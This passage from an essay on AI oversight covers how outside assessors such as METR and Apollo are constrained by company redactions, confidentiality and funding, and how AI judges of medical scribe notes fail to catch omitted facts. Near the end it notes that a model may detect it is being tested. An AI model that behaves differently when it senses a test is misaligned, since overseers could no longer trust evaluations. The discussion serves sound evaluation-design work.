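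Even when employees talk to Apollo Research, what they say may not reach the public. Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This helps keep readers from assuming that Apollo found no problems, but they still won't learn what the employee reported.

### When the evidence is secret

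In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument,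 since a second reader bound to secrecy could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the information. Transluce's agreement already includes a similar arrangement, in which its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though that committee is within the organisation.

METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, so its reviews are not mere endorsements. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied too heavily on a survey about the use of the company's models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

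METR also acknowledges the pressure it faces. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and left. By contrast, an American laboratory that must take part in proficiency testing can't quietly withdraw when it expects a bad score. METR depends on good relations with companies, and this influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

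Money can also make an assessor dependent. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

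### Blind tests in medicine

Abou Mrad and colleagues examine AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. Doctors can't read all the notes closely, so developers use other models to judge them. A scribe might leave out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a scribe may therefore choose one that leaves out more.

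A judge that guides development in this way is no longer an outside check on the result. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

One proposal is to compare each changed system with the old one on sealed cases that nobody used in development. The assessors would have had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version, and they wouldn't know which system wrote an answer or how the judge scored it. For high-risk changes that would be hard to reverse, the team would also test the system in the clinic where doctors will use it.

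This proposal calls for a test whenever a developer uses a judge to change the system. American laboratories, by contrast, must measure outside samples several times a year, whether or not anything has changed. A fixed schedule would suit AI systems too, because a vendor can update the model without renaming the product, and a hospital might not notice.

One objection is that medical text often has no agreed right answer. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist supplied the reference. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that doctors should resolve their disagreements when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a note kept the emergency instruction. When it may not have one, such as whether a note is complete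 enough, they argue that a report should show the range of doctors' views.

Sealed cases also become less useful once a developer uses the results to revise the system, because later versions may improve on those cases without improving elsewhere. Proficiency testing avoids this by sending new samples in every round, but writing new medical cases and having doctors grade them takes much more work than dividing a batch of serum into vials. A small set of cases can also miss rare harms, just as a small audit can.

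A sealed test hides the cases from the developer, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. To make that harder, hospitals could mix invented patients with real ones, much as the forensic laboratory in Houston adds disguised samples to its casework. But someone might act on an invented patient's record, and the invented cases would take up time in a busy clinic.

Reviewing real notes afterwards avoids both difficulties. If doctors draw a random sample of last month's unflagged notes, the scribe had no information about which ones they would read. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend such reviews and advise hiding the AI judge's verdict from the reviewing doctors. In a study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, so a doctor who sees that a note has passed may be less likely to notice the missing instruction.
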